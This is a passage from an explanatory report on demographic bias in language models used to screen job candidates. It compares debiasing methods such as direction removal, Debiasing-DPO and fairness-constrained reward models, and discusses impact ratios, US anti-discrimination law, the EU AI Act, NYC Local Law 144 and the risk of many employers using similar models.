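| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
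| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |

The college column shows results for an indirect signal of race. The researchers removed the names and added a line about membership of an alumni technology network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. The models might have been responding to differences in the colleges' prestige, but a race direction learned from other texts greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that at least part of it was due to race.

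The method also worked when the prompt named General Motors as the employer and set a strict limit on interviews. The four average racial gaps in that setting had ranged from 2.5 to 5.7 points, and all fell below 0.6. This is the best evidence so far that a method can keep a gap small when the prompt changes.

Some individual prompts left larger gaps than the average across all four, in both directions. With the brief legal reminder, Mistral favoured white candidates by 3.2 points. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. These individual results matter because an employer uses only one prompt, but each rests on about 220 decisions per group and could be due to chance.

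The change in acceptance rates is a more serious concern. With the legal reminder, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 43% to 72% for white candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the change in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of the bias, but closing this gap didn't require raising both rates, so the method also made the model more lenient. They did not check whether the model still picked the stronger candidates. A knowledge test doesn't measure that, and the prompts contained no detailed job description to judge the CVs against.

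### Training on answers written without the irrelevant facts

A developer could instead train the model to ignore the facts that bias it. Nam and Demszky (2026) did this in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*. They used a task similar to hiring, in which a model rates teachers from transcripts of lessons that human experts had already rated.

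Instructing models to consider only relevant information did not reliably reduce bias when they rated lessons from transcripts. Researchers kept the transcript the same but added a sentence to the prompt about the teacher, such as their experience, qualifications or race and gender, which should not have changed the rating. Praise for the teacher's formal education raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rating of instructional support by 1.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a less flattering description. All seven models also rated the lesson lower when the teacher was described as a white woman than when the teacher was described as a Black man, by 0.10 to 0.63 points.

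Their method, Debiasing-DPO, uses the model's own answers as training data. The model rates each transcript twice, with written reasoning, once with the extra sentence and once without. The DPO loss then trains it to prefer the reasoning it wrote without the sentence, even when the sentence is in the prompt. A second loss trains it to predict the experts' ratings:

total loss = weight₁ × DPO loss + weight₂ × SFT loss on the expert rating

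The second loss is there because DPO alone failed. In both larger models, versions of DPO without the second loss reduced the gap to zero by giving every lesson the same rating. SFT alone left the gap about the same in three models and increased it from 0.23 to 1.20 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows the combined method's results for instructional support. The researchers trained the models only on sentences about experience. The experience gap is between a favourable and an unfavourable description, and the demographic gap is between a white woman and a Black man. The last column is the rank correlation with the experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

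| Model | Gap for experience | Demographic gap | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | −0.47 → −0.07 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | −0.11 → −0.24 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | −0.46 → −0.01 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | −0.11 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.21 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 52% in accuracy, but most of this comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which started near zero. After training, none of the models agreed closely with the experts. The paper describes the method as less effective on demographics than on related facts such as qualifications. Still, the demographic gap narrowed in three of the four models, although they had seen no demographic examples in this training. Training did not stop users from influencing the models by stating their own rating. This influence grew in two of the models, reaching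 3.83 points in Qwen2.5 7B.

An employer could adapt the method by having the model assess each CV with and without the name. But the second loss needs a correct rating for each candidate, which hiring doesn't provide. The developer would also have to decide which facts are irrelevant. For example, a teaching certificate shouldn't affect the rating of a recorded lesson, but it should count when a school chooses whom to interview.

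### Why DPO can miss the behaviour it should teach

The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred answer gains relative to the other one. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts the other to a tenth. With β at 0.1:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × log 0.5 − 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.616

This is lower than the 0.693 before training, although the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than both.

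Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, found a large difference between DPO and SFT. The task was to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words, using at least one word like "confident" or "ambitious" and one like "caring" or "supportive". It required both kinds of trait because stereotypes give some occupations only one. Mahesh trained Llama 3.1 8B either on 750 sentences that met the requirement (SFT) or on 750 pairs in which only the preferred sentence met it (DPO). The test prompts did not mention the requirement.

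After SFT, 99.87% of the sentences met the requirement. After DPO, about 4.5% did, and two thirds contained neither kind of word. Mahesh concludes that preference learning can't teach a model to combine two requirements. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the SFT examples came from 18 templates that put the two kinds of word together, so the model could succeed by copying the pattern. The DPO run also used a quarter of SFT's learning rate, so it may have changed the model less.

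The result fits Nam and Demszky's finding that DPO needs a second loss to anchor it. But the result provides little evidence about discrimination, because the task involved no candidates and the score only counted words from two lists. A model could describe every nurse as "confident and caring" and still prefer women for nursing jobs.

### Putting a fairness limit on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, changed how the reward model learns from people's comparisons. For each comparison, let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the rater preferred. In the simplest version of their method, the average p must be nearly the same for every group:

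|average p for one group − average p for the reference group| ≤ γ

The training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that applies whenever the gap in average p between groups exceeds γ. If the average p is 0.75 for comparisons about men and 0.65 for those about women, the gap is 0.10, which exceeds a γ of 0.02 by 0.08. The penalty keeps increasing for as long as the gap exceeds γ.

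Two other versions apply the limit within parts of the data. One applies it separately to comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly and to those it ranks incorrectly. The other compares groups only among people who share some attribute that may legitimately matter. Choi and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, but it does not compare two versions of the same person, as a hiring audit would. They give age as an example of an attribute that may matter, because a tutoring chatbot can reasonably adapt to a pupil's age, but for hiring a developer would have to treat age as protected.

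All three versions limit differences in how well the reward model agrees with raters, but they don't limit differences in what it rewards. Suppose raters prefer a plan of technical practice for brothers and reassurance for sisters. A reward model that agrees with them 90% of the time in both cases satisfies the limit, and tuning on it would teach the language model to treat brothers and sisters differently. Choi and colleagues prove that a language model tuned with the constrained reward model will be at most slightly less fair than one tuned with an ordinary reward model, but this doesn't guarantee that the remaining gap is small.

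They tested the method on three small models with BBQ, where the reward model chose among the possible answers. With the simplest version, the bias score on questions that lacked enough information to answer fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2 2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Accuracy on these questions fell by less than a point for Gemma and rose for the other two. But the comparison was with the original language models, so some of the improvement could come from preference training itself. A comparison with a reward model trained on the same data without the limit would have shown whether it did.

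### Rewarding answers that sound less biased

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, trained Phi-2, a small language model without earlier preference tuning, using a reward model that scores how biased a text is. The reward model was trained on sets of four sentences in which other language models had picked the most and least biased. Phi-2 wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts, and GRPO trained it towards the less biased of the four, even when all of them were biased.

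| Test | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity, prompts about groups (0 to 1) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Average toxicity, prompts from the web (0 to 1) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Correct answers to BBQ questions that lack information | 27.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| Correct answers on a test of common misconceptions | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |

GRPO halved the first toxicity score, which was already close to zero. It raised accuracy on BBQ by 3.7 points, but the model still did slightly worse than random guessing among the three possible answers. With eight sampled answers per prompt instead of four, accuracy reached 37.8%. BBQ is not an independent test here, because some of the sentences used to train the reward model came from it.

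The gain did not carry over to Llama 3.2 3B, whose BBQ score fell from 48.7% to 47.2% although its toxicity scores improved. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions like those in BBQ. The training prompts covered age and disability, but the results cover only race, gender and religion.

The reward for inoffensive text is also poorly suited to hiring, because a model that answers only "1" or "2" can be biased without writing anything offensive. Demir and colleagues' method is closer to what an employer needs because it compares how the model treats two people, but the gap in yes/no decisions still grew.

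### Giving more weight to unbiased reasoning

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and change how its answers are combined into a decision. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had a model reason through each case 32 times. A second, smaller model scored every step of the reasoning from 0 (biased) to 1 (fair). The decision was a weighted vote over the 32 answers, in which answers with reasoning scored as fairer counted more.

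The scoring model was trained on about 255,000 reasoning steps written in answer to BBQ questions. GPT-4o-mini labeled each step as biased or not. Its labels matched those of three of the researchers 75% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 88% of the time.

The weight of an answer depends on r, the average score of its steps, and a setting τ:

weight = e^(r ÷ τ) ÷ sum of e^(r ÷ τ) over all the answers

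Suppose two pieces of reasoning end in "reject", each with a score of 0.70, and one ends in "interview", with a score of 0.93. At a τ of 0.2, the setting for most of the tests, "interview" gets 61% of the weight, so the final decision is "interview". At 0.8 it gets 40%, and the decision is "reject". Raising τ gives less priority to fair reasoning and brings the method closer to an ordinary majority vote.

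Without further training, the scoring model also helped on other tasks. In predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, it cut the gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75%. The paper also lists "job-candidate screening", but this task was to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and involved no job applicants or hiring decisions. The difference in how often the model guessed correctly for each gender shrank by more than 20%.

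Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the method mostly detects reasoning that openly refers to a group. It can also penalise the wrong answer. In one case, it gave a slightly lower score to reasoning that mentioned a racial statistic but relied on other facts than to reasoning that used race to reach its conclusion.

Such references are rare in hiring. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either as a factor in its reasoning. Given the same CV under two names, it accepted Tamika Williams for her long experience and leadership but rejected Todd Baker, partly for an outdated CV format and too much military work. Weighting by reasoning would probably leave votes like these almost unchanged.

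### Comparing the methods

| Method | Gap in decisions about candidates | New prompts and indirect signals | Quality of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Karvonen and Marks) | Mostly small with a short prompt | Gaps reopened with company details | Not measured |
| Removing directions (Karvonen and Marks) | Racial gaps mostly closed | Held for another employer and for colleges | Not measured; acceptance rates changed |
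| Debiasing-DPO (Nam and Demszky) | Tested on ratings of teachers | Mixed for facts not used in training | Slightly better agreement with experts, still low |
| SFT on balanced sentences (Mahesh) | Not tested | Not tested on candidates | Not measured |
| Limit on the reward model (Choi and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested on candidates | BBQ accuracy about the same or better |
| GRPO for less biased text (Reddy and colleagues) | Not tested | BBQ gain did not carry over to Llama | Not measured |
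| Weighting by reasoning (Hall and colleagues) | Tested on guessing occupations | Worked on new tasks, mostly for open bias | Accuracy mostly kept |

The evidence is strongest for removing the race and gender directions, but an employer that uses a commercial model through its developer's service can't do this. The obvious next experiment is to test a model changed this way on Castleman and colleagues' pairs of CVs, in which one candidate clearly has more of the required qualifications. If the model still picks that candidate as often as before, the change in its acceptance rate would matter much less, because the employer could adjust how many people it interviews.

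It isn't clear whether the method would work for age or disability. Graduation dates indicate both age and career progress, so removing an age direction could also remove information about experience. Disability covers very different conditions, which may not share one direction.

Correcting only race and gender bias could also make some candidates worse off. In the ten post-trained models that Wang and colleagues compared with their base versions, a disabled Black woman has about a 53% chance of being chosen over an equally qualified white man without a disability. If a developer removed her advantages for race and gender but left the disability penalty, her chance would fall to about 48%.

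## What small differences do to shortlists and across many employers

How much a gap of a few percentage points matters depends on how few applicants the employer selects, and on whether other employers use models with the same preferences.

### When only the top few get through

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to an employer, and a model scores them all. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, but group B's curve is 0.1 standard deviations lower. The gap between men's and women's ratings in Rozado's experiment was about this large, and it looked negligible. The employer selects everyone above a single cut-off.

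| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's selection rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of A | 5,000 | 4,602 | 0.92 |
| Top 10% of A | 1,000 | 836 | 0.84 |
| Top 1% of A | 100 | 76 | 0.76 |

As the cut-off rises, the gap between A's and B's chances shrinks from 4 percentage points to about a quarter of a point. But B's chance as a fraction of A's keeps falling, because two bell curves that almost coincide in the middle differ proportionally more at the extremes.

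GPT-3.5 scored Black men 0.68 points lower than Black women on average. At the cut-off that An and colleagues used, which about 35% of applicants passed, this difference made Black men roughly 0.92 times as likely to pass as Black women. The ratio would probably have been lower for an employer that interviewed only the top few applicants.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

American regulators and auditors compare selection rates with the impact ratio:

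impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure may put the group at an unlawful disadvantage. The rule comes from guidelines used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, combine it with a test of whether the gap is too large to be chance:

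z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A gap counts as adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and |z| is at least 1.96.

Take the average preference that Wang and colleagues found, where models choose a woman over an equally qualified man 53% of the time:

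impact ratio for men = 47% ÷ 53% = 0.89

With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, z is about 3.8, so the gap is almost certainly real. The model treats equal candidates differently but still passes, because its ratio of 0.89 is above 0.8. A model could choose the woman in 55% of direct contests like these and still pass. The 22 models in Rozado's main experiment chose women 56.9% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.76, so they would fail.

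A hiring process can also fail the test even if each stage passes. If an employer used the 53% model to draw up a shortlist and again to choose from it, and the preference had the same effect both times, the overall ratio would be 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79.

Bommasani and colleagues note that a low ratio can be enough to start an investigation and can serve as evidence in court. It doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, and the employer can respond that the procedure measures something the job requires.

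### Favouring a disadvantaged group can be unlawful too

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers both unequal outcomes (disparate impact) and unequal treatment (disparate treatment). It protects men as well as women and white applicants as well as Black ones. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*, a law firm's summary, quotes EEOC chair Andrea Lucas as saying the law's protections apply "equally to all American workers". An employer can't defend a model's preference for Black candidates by pointing out that human recruiters have the opposite bias.

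The laws on age and disability are less symmetrical. Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination but does not stop employers from preferring them to younger workers. Similarly, a person without a disability cannot sue because an employer favoured someone with one.

Some deliberate preferences remain lawful under voluntary affirmative action plans. According to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026), the EEOC withdrew its guidance on these plans in June, but the Supreme Court rulings that allow some of them still stand. A preference that a model picked up in training is unlikely to qualify, because the employer didn't plan it. But disparate treatment normally requires intent, and it isn't clear whose intent counts when a model makes the choice. An employer that kept using its model after tests showed a preference would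 have a harder time denying intent.

Federal support for the four-fifths rule is also weakening. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those behind the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the law or end private and state claims. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but none had appeared when the National Law Review covered the plan.

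AGG adds that the EEOC now gives priority to disparate treatment. Most current models lean slightly towards women and, less consistently, Black candidates, so their best-documented preferences could expose an employer to the kind of claim the agency is pursuing.

### Impact ratios for real candidates

Impact ratios for real applicants do not hold qualifications constant, unlike experiments with counterfactual pairs. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) calculated these ratios for about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. They compared nine language models with Match Score, a product of their employer, Eightfold, which sells hiring software.

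Software first removed names, locations and other personal details from the CVs. Each model then scored how well each candidate fitted the job, and the researchers used the model's median score as the cut-off for selection. They used candidates' self-reported gender and race only to calculate the results. The table gives the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
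|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |

DeepSeek R1 shows what auditing combined groups can reveal, because it passed on gender and on race separately but clearly failed on the two together. GPT-4o had the best ratio for combined groups of any language model in the comparison, at only 0.773. An audit of gender alone would have found it almost perfectly balanced, but its ratio for race alone was already 0.774, so combining race with gender revealed hardly anything new.

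GPT-4o selected 61.2% of Native American men and 79.1% of Asian men, which gives the ratio of 0.773. It selected 64.4% of Black men and 69.9% of white men, a ratio of 0.92. The lowest ratio among 14 combined groups is also likely to come from a small group whose rate was low partly by chance. Even for race alone, GPT-4o's ratio has a margin of error of ±0.071, so the true value could be above 0.8.

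Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias inside the language models, but their data can't show this. The groups may have differed in qualifications or applied for different jobs, and nobody tested whether changing a candidate's race would have changed the score. Match Score's results are some evidence that the gaps were avoidable. It ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models, and its ratios were close to 1.

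However, that comparison probably makes Match Score look better than it is. Candidates counted as "successful" if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job, and the data came from Eightfold's own bias audit. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, the ratings would have helped produce the outcomes they seemed to predict.

The median is also a lenient cut-off. GPT-4o selected more than two thirds of the candidates. An employer that took only the top few could find larger relative gaps between demographic groups. The data did not include age or disability.

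### Why each job needs its own ratio

The study by Bommasani and colleagues examines hiring algorithms in actual use, though these were not language models. Between December 2018 and December 2022, employers used the company pymetrics to test applicants with 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each employer, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier then either recommended an applicant or did not.

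The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates is 0.90 times the highest, so the data as a whole pass the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then calculated a ratio for each position that had enough applicants. After correction for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions were popular, and received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes the first figure as a share of Black applicants, but the share of applicants is 30.7%.)

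Gaps in different jobs can cancel out when an auditor combines them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 40 | 70 | 0.57 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule on its own, but the two combined pass easily. A language model that prefers men for construction and women for care work could also pass when its results are combined across jobs.

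These results don't show that the classifiers would have treated equally good applicants differently. The researchers had no measure of how good applicants were, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. But the gaps arose even though the games contained no names or CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every classifier before use.

### What the European and New York rules would detect

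The EU's AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, lists that regulation as in force. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime.

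From that date, developers will have to assess the risks of a hiring system and examine its training data for bias, and employers will have to assign people to oversee it. The Act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or require a test with counterfactual pairs, so whether anyone finds a 53% preference will depend on how the developer tests. The word counts for Olmo suggest that a developer that checked only the training data could easily miss such a preference.

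The amendment may make unequal outcomes easier to measure. Developers need to know applicants' race or disability to compare selection rates, but European privacy law restricts the use of that data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data in some kinds of bias detection.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. The law allows the use of an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates receive notice, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

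The audit reports impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, so it would pick up low ratios for combined groups, like those in the Eightfold comparison. It doesn't cover age or disability, so it would miss the penalties for older and disabled candidates. The law also sets no minimum ratio, and ratios for real applicants mix any preference the model has with differences in the applicants' qualifications.

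The audit might also miss a gap in one job. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and that its sample calculation appears to combine all of the data. With the data combined this way, pymetrics would have passed.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's blog, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

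### When many employers use similar models

An applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly can apply to another, but this helps less if the second employer's model has the same preferences. Bone and colleagues measured this risk using the callback rates from their ten pairs of base and post-trained models. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials.

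The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained models 17.3%. For comparison, if each model independently had an even chance of placing a candidate below the threshold, at least nine of the ten would do so for about 1% of candidates. If all ten always agreed, they would exclude half of the candidates.

To find out what the models agreed on, the researchers split the agreement into two parts. First they averaged each candidate's callback rate over all eight demographic versions, so that the effects of race, sex and age cancelled out. The correlation between two models' averages was 0.377 higher after post-training. Then they subtracted the young white male version's callback rate from that of each other version. The correlation between two models' differences rose by only 0.092.

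Most of the extra exclusion therefore comes from models making the same choices for reasons other than the candidate's demographics. The most likely reason is merit, because the post-trained models respond much more to qualifications. A weak candidate whom a base model might have picked by chance now loses to the same stronger rival at almost every employer. The results for separate groups fit this explanation, because exclusion rose in all of them. After post-training, even the least excluded group had 12.2% of its candidates excluded, more than the 8.3% in the most excluded group before post-training.

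Some of this agreement may not be about merit. The profiles named a university, which the measures of qualifications didn't include, so the models may favor the same universities. The rival's name and graduation date also stayed the same across all eight versions, so a shared bias for or against the rival would be counted as agreement about merit. The effect of such a bias is probably small, since demographics explained very little of the variation in callback rates.

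Demographic bias affects which candidates are excluded. The post-trained models excluded 14.5% of younger candidates and 20.1% of older ones. Across the eight groups, the gap between the lowest and highest exclusion rates widened from 5.4 percentage points in the base models to 9.5 in the post-trained ones. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, however, fell from nearly three to less than two. Post-training increased the share of older candidates excluded everywhere, and also greatly increased the share of younger ones.

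"Excluded" is a strong word for this measure, because a candidate whom every model chose in 45% of trials would count as excluded but would still have a 99.7% chance of at least one callback from ten independent applications. When the researchers tried other thresholds, the post-trained models still excluded more candidates wherever most models had to agree. The exclusion rates themselves were much less stable, and when the models rated one applicant at a time, the rates for the eight groups rose from 0.4–0.9% to 47–55%.

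In the pymetrics data, which come from real applicants, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected by the classifiers for all four. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. One reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. In a few cases, two companies used the same classifier.

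Bommasani and colleagues also analysed a field experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in the experiment were about as common as independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. But the experiment's designers had made the CVs similarly appealing, so the companies had few differences in merit to agree on. Real applicants differ in quality, so even independent recruiters would reject some of the same people.

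The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics classifiers. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. But applicants who applied only to positions connected to their earlier choices needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

An employer can't detect this problem by auditing its own model. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run the same audit on many firms' models and measure how closely the models' biases match. They also suggest that firms tune models on their own data rather than on the same public datasets. That might make the models' judgements more varied but might not remove the age penalty, which grew after post-training in models from most of the ten developers.
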